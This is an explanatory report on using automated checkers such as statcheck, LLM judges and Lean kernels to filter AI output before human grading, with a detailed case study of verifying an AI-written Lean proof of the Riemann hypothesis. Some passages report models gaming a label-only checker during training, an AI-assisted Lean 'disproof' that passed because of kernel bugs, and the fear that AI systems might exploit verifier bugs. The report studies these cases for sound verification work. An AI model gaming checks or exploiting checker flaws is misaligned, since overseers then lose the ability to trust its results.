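# Automated checkers as a first filter before human grading of AI output

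## What automated checkers do before a human grades

An automated checker is software that applies a fixed rule to a piece of work, so the same work always gets the same verdict. Compilers and the machines that mark multiple-choice exams are examples. AI systems now produce proofs, programs, calculations and research reports faster than people can read them, so graders often run a checker first. The checker then acts as a *first filter*, whose verdict determines which outputs people read or which aspects of an output they can skip.

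Automated checkers are used as a first filter because human grading is costly. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls expert graders the gold standard for judging what language models write, but names their cost as one of the main bottlenecks in evaluation. A filter is meant to reduce the *grading burden*, the human time needed to judge a set of outputs, counted in items read and minutes per item.

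### One answer and its faults

In an invented example, a farming cooperative asks an AI system whether a new fertiliser raised its wheat yields, and supplies a spreadsheet covering thirty plots. The answer contains a statistical test, the short script that produced it, and three references. The reported result is t(28) = 2.14, p = .004. The script treats a blank cell as a yield of zero. The first reference is to an article that does not exist, the second is to a real article about barley that found no effect, and the third is fine. Another problem is not visible on the page. The cooperative spread the fertiliser over whole fields, three treated and three untreated, so the thirty plots are not thirty independent observations and the test is wrong for the data.

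Software can find three of these faults. A program can recompute the p-value from the other two numbers and get about .04, ten times the printed figure. A unit test (a small program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the result against the expected one) exposes the blank cell, if somebody thought to test one. A search of a bibliographic database finds no record of the first article. These checks miss the problem with the barley article and the mistake about fields. Anyone who opened the barley article would see the problem in a few minutes, but finding the mistake about fields takes a reader who knows how to design an experiment.

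Real AI reports contain a similar mixture. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes a report in which every statement cites either code or a paper. Scientists tested 102 statements from three reports against their own analyses and searches. They could support 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those drawn from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. Three reports are a small sample, and the percentages for a 2025 system are surely out of date. The ordering is more interesting, because the interpretive statements did worst and are also the hardest to write rules for.

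A filter could save work on the fertiliser answer in two ways. It could reject the whole answer because of the invented reference, which would reduce the number of answers people read. Or it could recompute the p-value so that the grader can skip that check and think about the fields instead, which would reduce the time spent on each answer. Which one makes sense depends on how the fault affects the rest of the work. If a proof assistant (a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language) finds a broken step, there is no proof yet and little reason to read on. A report with one wrong p-value may still be worth grading.

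Several automated checkers can assess the same piece of work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that has to repair a login flaw. Tests check that the program now refuses an empty password, other software scans the code without running it, and a language model uses a written rubric to assess the code's quality. A team can require the work to pass every grader, so any one failure rejects it, or it can add up weighted scores.

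### Fixed rules and model opinions

That rubric-reading language model is known as an LLM judge, and it may grade the same output differently the next time. It is not a checker in the sense defined above, though programmers call both "verifiers" or "graders" and often put them in the same pipeline.

How often an AI judge changes its verdict on identical input varies widely. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 choose the better of two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts, then repeated the run with the same model version and with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four other judges ten times each on identical input and measured flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, so the steadiest judge behaved almost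 like a fixed rule. For the main judge in that study, as in Yorke's, the flips mostly cancelled out in the total. That makes them tolerable for a leaderboard but not for a first filter, which acts on each verdict separately.

A judge with a fixed threshold is still not a checker, because its scores can vary between identical runs. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) had a language model score 296 students' exams. They kept a score only if it reached a chosen share of the available points, and left the rest to people. They kept the model's score for 47% of the items when the threshold was half marks, and for 27% when it was full marks. Even with a fixed threshold, a student's total typically differed by about 2 points out of 60 between two identical runs.

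A rule-based checker gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based programs that compare an AI system's final answer to a maths problem with the reference answer. An answer that passed was almost certainly correct (precision above 99%), but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more on harder datasets. The rules can miss a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5π where the key has 90°, or "3 hours" where it has "180 minutes". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a direct comparison on one standard set of maths problems, where a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The survey also reports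 an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference, so the results depend heavily on which configuration someone picks.

A fixed rule can also return no verdict, an option judges seldom use. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) compares the two approaches on programs that may or may not mishandle computer memory. The conventional analysis program CPAchecker made no wrong calls but left 247 cases undecided, whereas Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 bugs but raised 354 false alarms. A person has to review all 247 undecided cases, but at least knows which ones they are.

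### What gets past a filter

A *false alarm* is a sound output that the checker rejects. A *miss* is an error of the kind the checker exists to find, which it nevertheless passes. An *out-of-scope error* is one that the rule does not cover, as with the barley article and a program that only looks up whether titles exist. Any error still there after the filter has run, whether a miss or an out-of-scope error, is a *residual error*. (Research on answer checkers usually counts a correct answer as the "positive" case, so its "false negatives" are false alarms.)

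The p-value program in the fertiliser example is a real tool called statcheck, which Nuijten and Polanin describe in *statcheck* (2020). It converts an article to plain text, searches for test results in the standard format of psychology journals, recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and compares it with the reported value, allowing for rounding. It raises a false alarm when researchers have legitimately multiplied a p-value to correct for running many tests, because the corrected value no longer matches the uncorrected statistic.

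Its blind spots are harder to classify. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) compared statcheck with a manual search of 49 articles and found that statcheck had read 67.5% of the results. Most of the others were in tables or had an extra number in the middle of the string. Whether a wrong p-value in a table counts as a miss or as out of scope depends on how the rule is worded, and anyone who quotes a detection rate should say which they mean. Either way, the danger for the grader is that "no inconsistencies found" may cover only two thirds of the numbers. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) points out that underlying errors need not show up as inconsistencies. If the fertiliser answer were corrected to p = .04, statcheck would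 pass it even though the test is wrong.

Errors also differ in what a person needs to find them. Any careful person could find an *effort-limited error* given enough time. Only someone with the relevant expertise would recognise a *knowledge-limited error*, and a grader with that expertise is a *specialist reader*. A reasonable first approximation is to leave effort-limited errors to software and the rest to specialist readers, since people are bad at dull checks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into their journal versions and estimate that 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained, although anyone could have looked them up.

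Even a tedious check, such as comparing two answers, may need an expert to set it up. Somebody has to know that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, and Huang and colleagues note that writing such rules takes time and domain expertise. Having a strong language model write the checker does not yet solve this problem. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well models write checkers for the work of AI agents, the checkers written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 valid outputs, and those written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 480.

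Automated checkers can also apply expert knowledge that has been written into rules. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) builds tests for AI-written planning models from the theory of how an optimal plan should change when the data change. A program can run these tests to catch violations of the theory that few non-specialists would spot. The tests cannot raise a false alarm, and there are proofs of what they cannot detect.

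Some errors that people can catch with enough care are still hard to check automatically. On the chemistry exam, Cvengros and Kortemeyer found that the language model graded the one question with a hand-drawn graph worse than chance, although a careful person with the sample solution could see whether a line has the right slope. Newer models may well read such graphs better, but their grades would still be judgments rather than the result of a fixed rule. On the same exam, the model also caught an error that a teaching assistant missed. A student wrote ²⁰³Ti where the answer was ²⁰³Tl, and the assistant, who knew the chemistry, gave full marks, probably after misreading the handwriting.

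### The arithmetic of a first filter

Suppose *N* outputs arrive and a share *p* of them hold at least one detectable error, meaning an error of the kind the checker exists to find. The checker rejects a share *s* of those (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the others (the false-alarm rate). The rejected share is then

$$r = ps + (1-p)f.$$

Epidemiologists know this formula as the share of people who test positive for a disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by splitting the population into people with and without the disease. Their "sensitivity" is *s*, and one minus their "specificity" is *f*.

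Suppose, for illustration, that *N* = 1,000, *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02. Then *r* = 0.27 + 0.014 = 0.284.

| | Rejected | Passed to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a detectable error | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Without one | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Suppose a full grading takes 60 minutes, and the filter does enough of the checking to cut that to 54. Without the filter, people spend 1,000 hours grading all 1,000 outputs. With it, they grade only the 716 that pass, at 54 minutes each, which takes about 644 hours and saves 35.6%. Rejecting outputs accounts for 28.4 percentage points of that saving, and the shorter grading time accounts for the other 7.2.

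That calculation bins 14 sound outputs unread. If a person instead takes 5 minutes to confirm each rejection, the saving drops to 33.2%. In general, with *m* minutes for an unaided grading, *m′* for a grading after the filter and *c* for confirming a rejection, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{(1-r)\,m' + r\,c}{m}.$$

Confirmation takes nearly 24 hours in the example, or about 100 minutes per rescued output. That is little time for a long proof, but it may be a waste for an answer that the AI system could produce again in seconds. The 14 rescued outputs also need grading, which brings the saving to 31.9%. The calculation assumes that people confirm correctly. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory done with AI help, describes sorting a model's false alarms by hand as itself a point of failure, with no measured error rate.

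The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the rule. On 1,000 outputs, the filter with confirmation saves 332 hours, so an expert could spend many hours programming the rule and still save time overall. There is much less time to spare on 20 outputs, where the filter saves less than seven hours.

Nuijten and Polanin cite a sensitivity between 85.3% and 100% and a specificity between 96% and 100% for statcheck, so the example's rates are plausible, at least for results the program can read. At the worst end of both ranges, *s* = 0.853 and *f* = 0.04, the checker still rejects 284 outputs, but 28 of these are false alarms instead of 14, and 44 faulty outputs get through instead of 30. Nobody could tell the two checkers apart by counting rejections. To learn *s* and *f*, somebody has to grade a sample by hand and compare those grades with the checker's results, which is how Edwards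 and colleagues recommend estimating them for medical tests.

The false-alarm rate deserves the most suspicion because it applies to sound outputs, which are the larger group. If the GPT-6 Astra checkers' rate of roughly 35% carried over to the example, the checker would reject about 244 sound outputs along with the 270 faulty ones. Even a low rate causes trouble when errors are rare. With *p* = 0.02 and the original *s* and *f*, the checker rejects 18 faulty outputs and about 20 sound ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, found a similar pattern. Most of the suspicious references were valid variants or mismatched records, and 30 were fabrications. Because *f* is a rate per output, it also rises with the number of items checked in each output. A report with ten numbers, each carrying an independent 2% risk of a false alarm, has an 18%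 chance of at least one.

If 20% of the outputs contain an error that only a specialist would recognise, independently of whether they also contain a detectable error, then 200 of the original thousand have one. The filter rejects about 57 of these for other reasons, and about 143 remain among the 716. The specialist reads fewer outputs, but the proportion with such an error is still 20%. If the AI system repairs the rejected outputs and sends them back, the 57 may well return with their p-values corrected and the errors that only a specialist would recognise still in place.

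Independence is the assumption to question. Suppose careless work is careless throughout, so that 40% of the outputs with a detectable error also hold an expert-only one. To keep the overall share at 20%, the rate among the others must be about 11.4%. Then roughly 90 expert-only errors remain among the 716, and the rate falls to 12.6%: the filter has removed errors outside its rule, because they kept company with errors inside it. If all 200 sat in outputs with detectable errors, about 20 would remain. The relation could also run the other way, say if a system makes few slips on hard problems but misunderstands them more often. In the extreme case, with no overlap at all, 196 remain and the rate rises to 27%. (All these figures assume that the checker's detection rate is the same whether or not an expert-only error is present.)

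There is some evidence that work with errors a checker can catch is also more likely to have errors only an expert would catch. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected from the preprint server arXiv and found 4.5 times the rate of non-existent citations seen in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so bad references and other faults do seem to occur together. Still, a moderator's rejection is a crude proxy for an error only an expert would catch, and similar links have failed to hold up before. An earlier study reported more inconsistent p-values in papers whose authors would not share their data, but Claesen and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger dataset and found no robust evidence for the connection.

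Training can also weaken the correlation between the errors a checker detects and those only an expert would find. When developers reward an AI system for passing a checker, the system may learn to avoid the detectable errors but keep making the others. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels. Models trained with such rewards listed labels instead of working out the rule behind them, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A correlation measured on last year's model may therefore not hold for its successor. To test whether it does, specialists can fully grade a random sample of the rejected outputs, alongside the ones that passed, and compare how often each group contains an expert-only error.

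## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood family at the negative even numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The release, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, consisted of a four-page note and 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, with about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version because it ran past 250,000 pages, so referees had no paper to review. He had not yet mastered large parts of the argument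 himself.

Nobody could have graded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it. A referee who read ten pages of Alpöge's prose version every day would need 68 years to finish. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) notes that its first version contained an error. The Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis proof as correct one day after its release.

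### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has two parts. The *formal statement* is the theorem's claim, written in Lean's language, and the proof is a separate piece of code. Three lines are enough to show the difference:

```
def Absurd : Prop := 0 = 1
theorem one_eq_one : 1 = 1 := Eq.refl 1
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by omega
```

The first line names a false statement. It compiles because a statement only has to be well formed. The second line, an example from the tutorial site Learn X in Y Minutes, has a statement to the left of the `:=` sign and a proof to the right. `Eq.refl` is the rule that everything equals itself, applied here to 1. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks proofs much as other programming languages stop a programmer from putting text where a number belongs. `Eq.refl 1` has the type `1 = 1`, so offering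 it as a proof of `Absurd` would produce an error message.

In the third line, `omega` is a tactic, a small program that searches for a proof so the author doesn't have to write one. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that tactics and handwritten proofs both end up as the same kind of object, called a term. Another small program, the kernel, then checks the term against Lean's rules of logic. When people compile a Lean project, Lean reads the source files, runs the tactics, passes the resulting terms to the kernel and stores what the kernel accepts. As long as the kernel works, it makes no difference to the result if a tactic is full of bugs or an AI system wrote the code by trial and error.

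The kernel only checks that a theorem follows from its axioms, and any file can declare new ones. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The placeholder `sorry` also lets people compile a project while some of its proofs are missing. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom, so the command `#print axioms` exposes both problems by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the list should contain at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

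Most projects also build on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised definitions and theorems. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, written by more than 700 contributors. Alpöge's proof uses Mathlib directly and is about seven times as long as Mathlib itself.

### Whether the statement is right

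Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog, listing four questions to ask about any theorem that somebody "checked in Lean". A large batch of AI-written mathematics from OpenAI prompted the post. Buzzard wants to know if the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, if the code compiles, if it contains a proof of that statement, and if the proof is sound or relies on a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), around the same four questions.

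Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a specialist reader, since a statement can compile without being a *faithful statement*, one that says what the original mathematical claim says. Here is the one that Alpöge's code proves, with a comment added to each line:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                              -- for every complex number s,
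    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)              -- if s is a zero of the zeta function,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))     -- but not one of -2, -4, -6, ...
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                         -- and not the number 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                         -- then its real part is 1/2
```

The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns it a value there, and the condition in the definition excludes that point.

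This definition comes from Mathlib, not from Alpöge, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had therefore vetted it before anyone had a proof to defend. The definition of `riemannZeta` also has to be right, and there is good evidence that it is. Loeffler and Stoll's project produced a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would be hard to prove with a faulty theory of zeta and L-functions.

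A second formal result makes the zeta function almost unnecessary for a sceptic. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality,

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n \quad \text{for all } n > 5040,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of *n* and $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality in Lean. Anyone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can read a statement about divisors instead.

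Other theorems are much harder to vet in this way. When Buzzard wrote his post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. If Mathlib had lacked the zeta function, the Riemann proof could have compiled just as quickly but taken much longer to certify.

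### Compiling the code

Compiling a proof takes no mathematical skill, but it can take a very large computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its system had written in 11 days. The company asked Buzzard, a leading expert in the field, to look at it. He was formalising a different proof of the theorem, as he describes in *FLT* (2026), also on the Xena blog. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

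The Riemann proof is longer, but more people had suitable machines ready. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules (Lean's word for its source files) without an error and published his logs as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of others reported the same result within a day. Even on a high-end Amazon cloud machine, a full build took 21 hours, according to a Chinese press report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

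A build can succeed without checking the main theorem, because Lean reports no errors in a file that it never opens. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, therefore tell authors to make sure that the build includes the file with that theorem. Sutherland's axiom check covered this, because it named the five main theorems individually (the Riemann hypothesis and four related results). All five depend only on the three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library that the proof uses.

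### Comparing the statements

Lean lets users define new notation, which is convenient for mathematicians but can also be used to cheat. A file could end with a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` whose statement looks right, although an earlier file has changed the meaning of one of its symbols. Searching 17 million lines by eye for such a change was impractical.

Statement-comparison tools make the search unnecessary. Somebody first writes a short *challenge* file in a trusted environment, with the theorems as they ought to read and `sorry` in place of each proof. The file for the Riemann hypothesis imports only Mathlib. A tool called comparator then compares each statement in the challenge, and every definition it depends on directly or indirectly, with its counterpart in the submitted *solution*. It rejects the solution if anything differs. Sutherland also ran a second, independent tool,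 which went through 51,692 definitions and other declarations in the challenge and matched all five theorems.

Tactics are programs that run while Lean compiles, so malicious code among 17 million lines could still interfere with the software that is supposed to check it. Comparator therefore compiles the solution in a sandbox and writes the finished proof to an export, a plain data file that lists declarations and terms and contains nothing that runs. The kernels read the export outside the sandbox, where code in the original files can't reach them. If malicious code has tampered with the export, the file either still contains a valid proof of the challenge or fails the check.

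An export also lets people check a proof without compiling it. The Riemann export is 7.7 GB compressed and 61.6 GB unpacked, and Sutherland put it online with a digital fingerprint. Volunteers who compiled the code on their own machines produced the same file. Anyone whose computer has about 100 GB of memory can download the export and run the kernels on it directly.

### Whether the kernel is right

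Most users would have considered Buzzard's fourth question a formality until 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

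Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel mishandled nested data types, such as a tree whose branches sit inside a list. To process one, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there was enough to derive `False`. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have caught the expression, but a tactic can send a declaration straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

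Lean users guard against such bugs by running a second kernel written by someone else. The main one, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. It did check the spot that the official kernel overlooked, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that happened to let the expression in Kumar's proof through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its author had ported that part of the code. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work if people keep them up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is fair for accidental errors, but someone looking for an exploit can deliberately combine two known bugs, which makes the protection weaker than the number of kernels suggests.

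Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is less convinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also objects that a complete proof that other programs can check takes up a lot of memory, and that designs such as Isabelle's need not store one. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This is evidence against Paulson's first point, but Selsam was looking for bugs, so the point may still hold for proofs that people actually submitted. The file for the Riemann proof is large, at 61.6 GB, but without it the volunteers could not have checked the proof with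 anyone else's kernel.

More bugs followed as AI systems became better at finding them. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one that the security firm Trail of Bits found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The bug was outside the kernel, in a routine for cutting up strings of text. It made Lean display its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Nanoda is written in a different programming language, Rust, and does not use the faulty routine.

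In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner attributes the alarm to the number of bugs that AI models were finding and to the fear that it might be easier for an AI system to exploit a bug than to prove a theorem. He had not seen any system exploit a bug without being asked, but the fear is relevant to the Riemann proof because parts of its code bypass Lean's front end and leave the kernel as the only safeguard. The community responded by writing more kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, now has 36 checkers.

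Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Two days after Gopinathan's report, he began with a more modest checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, doesn't have to justify each step, because a single proof covers the whole program. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that its statements are true of some collection of sets. A contradiction cannot be true of any collection of sets, so con-leche cannot accept one unless set theory itself is inconsistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), con-leche does less work than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

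The checking is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and Claude wrote the program that people then used to check a proof by Claude. Both problems are less serious than they sound. A bug in the official kernel would do harm only if it let through a false proof about con-leche and con-leche also had a flaw that the Riemann proof happened to depend on. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program is more plausible, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

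All these kernels implement the same logic, so they would share any flaw in it. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) sharpen this result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* by proving that, for a broad class of statements about whole numbers and sets of them, Lean can prove exactly what this extended set theory can. Since the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement in this class, believing the Lean proof requires little more than mathematicians already assume.

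### The results of the kernel runs

Sutherland's log from the evening of 20 November gives these results:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second attempt | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
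| Official kernel | Export | No verdict yet | Still running on one thread |

Some of these results needed a person to interpret them. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they did not support one of its data types. A newer version of con-leche supported it. Counting every unfinished run as a rejection would have raised several false alarms about a correct proof.

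The communities issued their certificate the next day and listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier still counted the official kernel's run on the export as unfinished on the morning of 22 November, so the communities may have meant its check of the compiled modules. This discrepancy hardly weakens the case, since the official kernel had accepted every module and several other kernels had accepted the export. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also checked the proof afresh from Alpöge's original files. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the build, the axiom check, the official kernel and nanoda all finished without errors.

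Sutherland and Rubinstein both had Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, the company behind the proof, run the software that checked it. However, fixed programs produced the verdicts, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the runs.

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but Jay reports that they could remove only about 8% and that their trimmed version never compiled. The new version builds in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, if Mathlib is already in place. By the next day Rubinstein had run comparator on it with six kernels, including the official one. The run took five hours, and all six accepted the proof. Rubinstein's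 cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland used the sandbox and got the same result. The theorem statements had not changed, so nobody had to vet them again, and the rewrite added almost nothing to the work of grading.

### What was left for people

The checkers removed nearly all of the reading. A specialist had to read only a definition of a few lines and the definitions it depends on, and other people had done that reading before the proof existed. Dozens of volunteers spent about a day supplying the machines, writing the challenge file and sorting out the runs that stopped early.

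A mathematician cannot learn from any of this why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof was correct, but almost nobody could follow it, and Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from beginning to end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collects early reactions, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's expectation that distilling the proof's ideas will take years. Torres also mentions a 940-page draft proof by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, which appeared online on the day of Alpöge's release. It was written in prose that people could follow and dispute, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

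People began to explain the proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps. The first and hardest sets an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually make those sums exceed the limit. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros with real part below 1/2.

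Sernau's team also published a longer edition of the new proof, about 300,000 lines with documentation for human readers. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide grew from 164 to 265 pages between 21 and 22 November. The second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions but does not yet fully prove any of them.

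## OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and mismatched Lean statements

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was a few lines long, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. Few AI-written theorems have such a statement. On 6 October 2026, about six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in number theory, geometry, computer science and other fields. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

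The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the model could write manuscripts, one of them 199 pages, far faster than mathematicians could referee them. A complete Lean proof lets a referee skip the argument and read only the statement, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered formalisations of only "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

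### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional shapes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture. That conjecture predicts which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by such equations.

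Pupils make a sign error when they expand *a* − (*b* − *c*) as *a* − *b* − *c* instead of *a* − *b* + *c*. Such errors do the most damage when they change whether two terms cancel. In three-dimensional space, for example, the cross product **u** × **v** of two vectors changes sign when the vectors swap places, so **u** × **v** + **v** × **u** is always zero. An author who forgot the sign change would get twice **u** × **v**, and could build an elaborate object from a quantity that is really zero. Any later work that relied on that object would fail too.

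Such a slip is in principle an effort-limited error, since anyone could find it by redoing the calculation, but only a specialist can follow a calculation about Weil classes well enough to do that. An attempt at a complete Lean proof would have exposed the error without anyone having to redo the calculation, because the false equation has no proof and the code would not have compiled. Buzzard notes on Xena that none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code.

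By 10 October, another 14 of the proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Buzzard still counted three withdrawals on 12 November. That is 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but it is weak evidence of how many contain serious errors, because five weeks is a short time to referee even one hard paper and probably nobody outside OpenAI had read most of the manuscripts closely.

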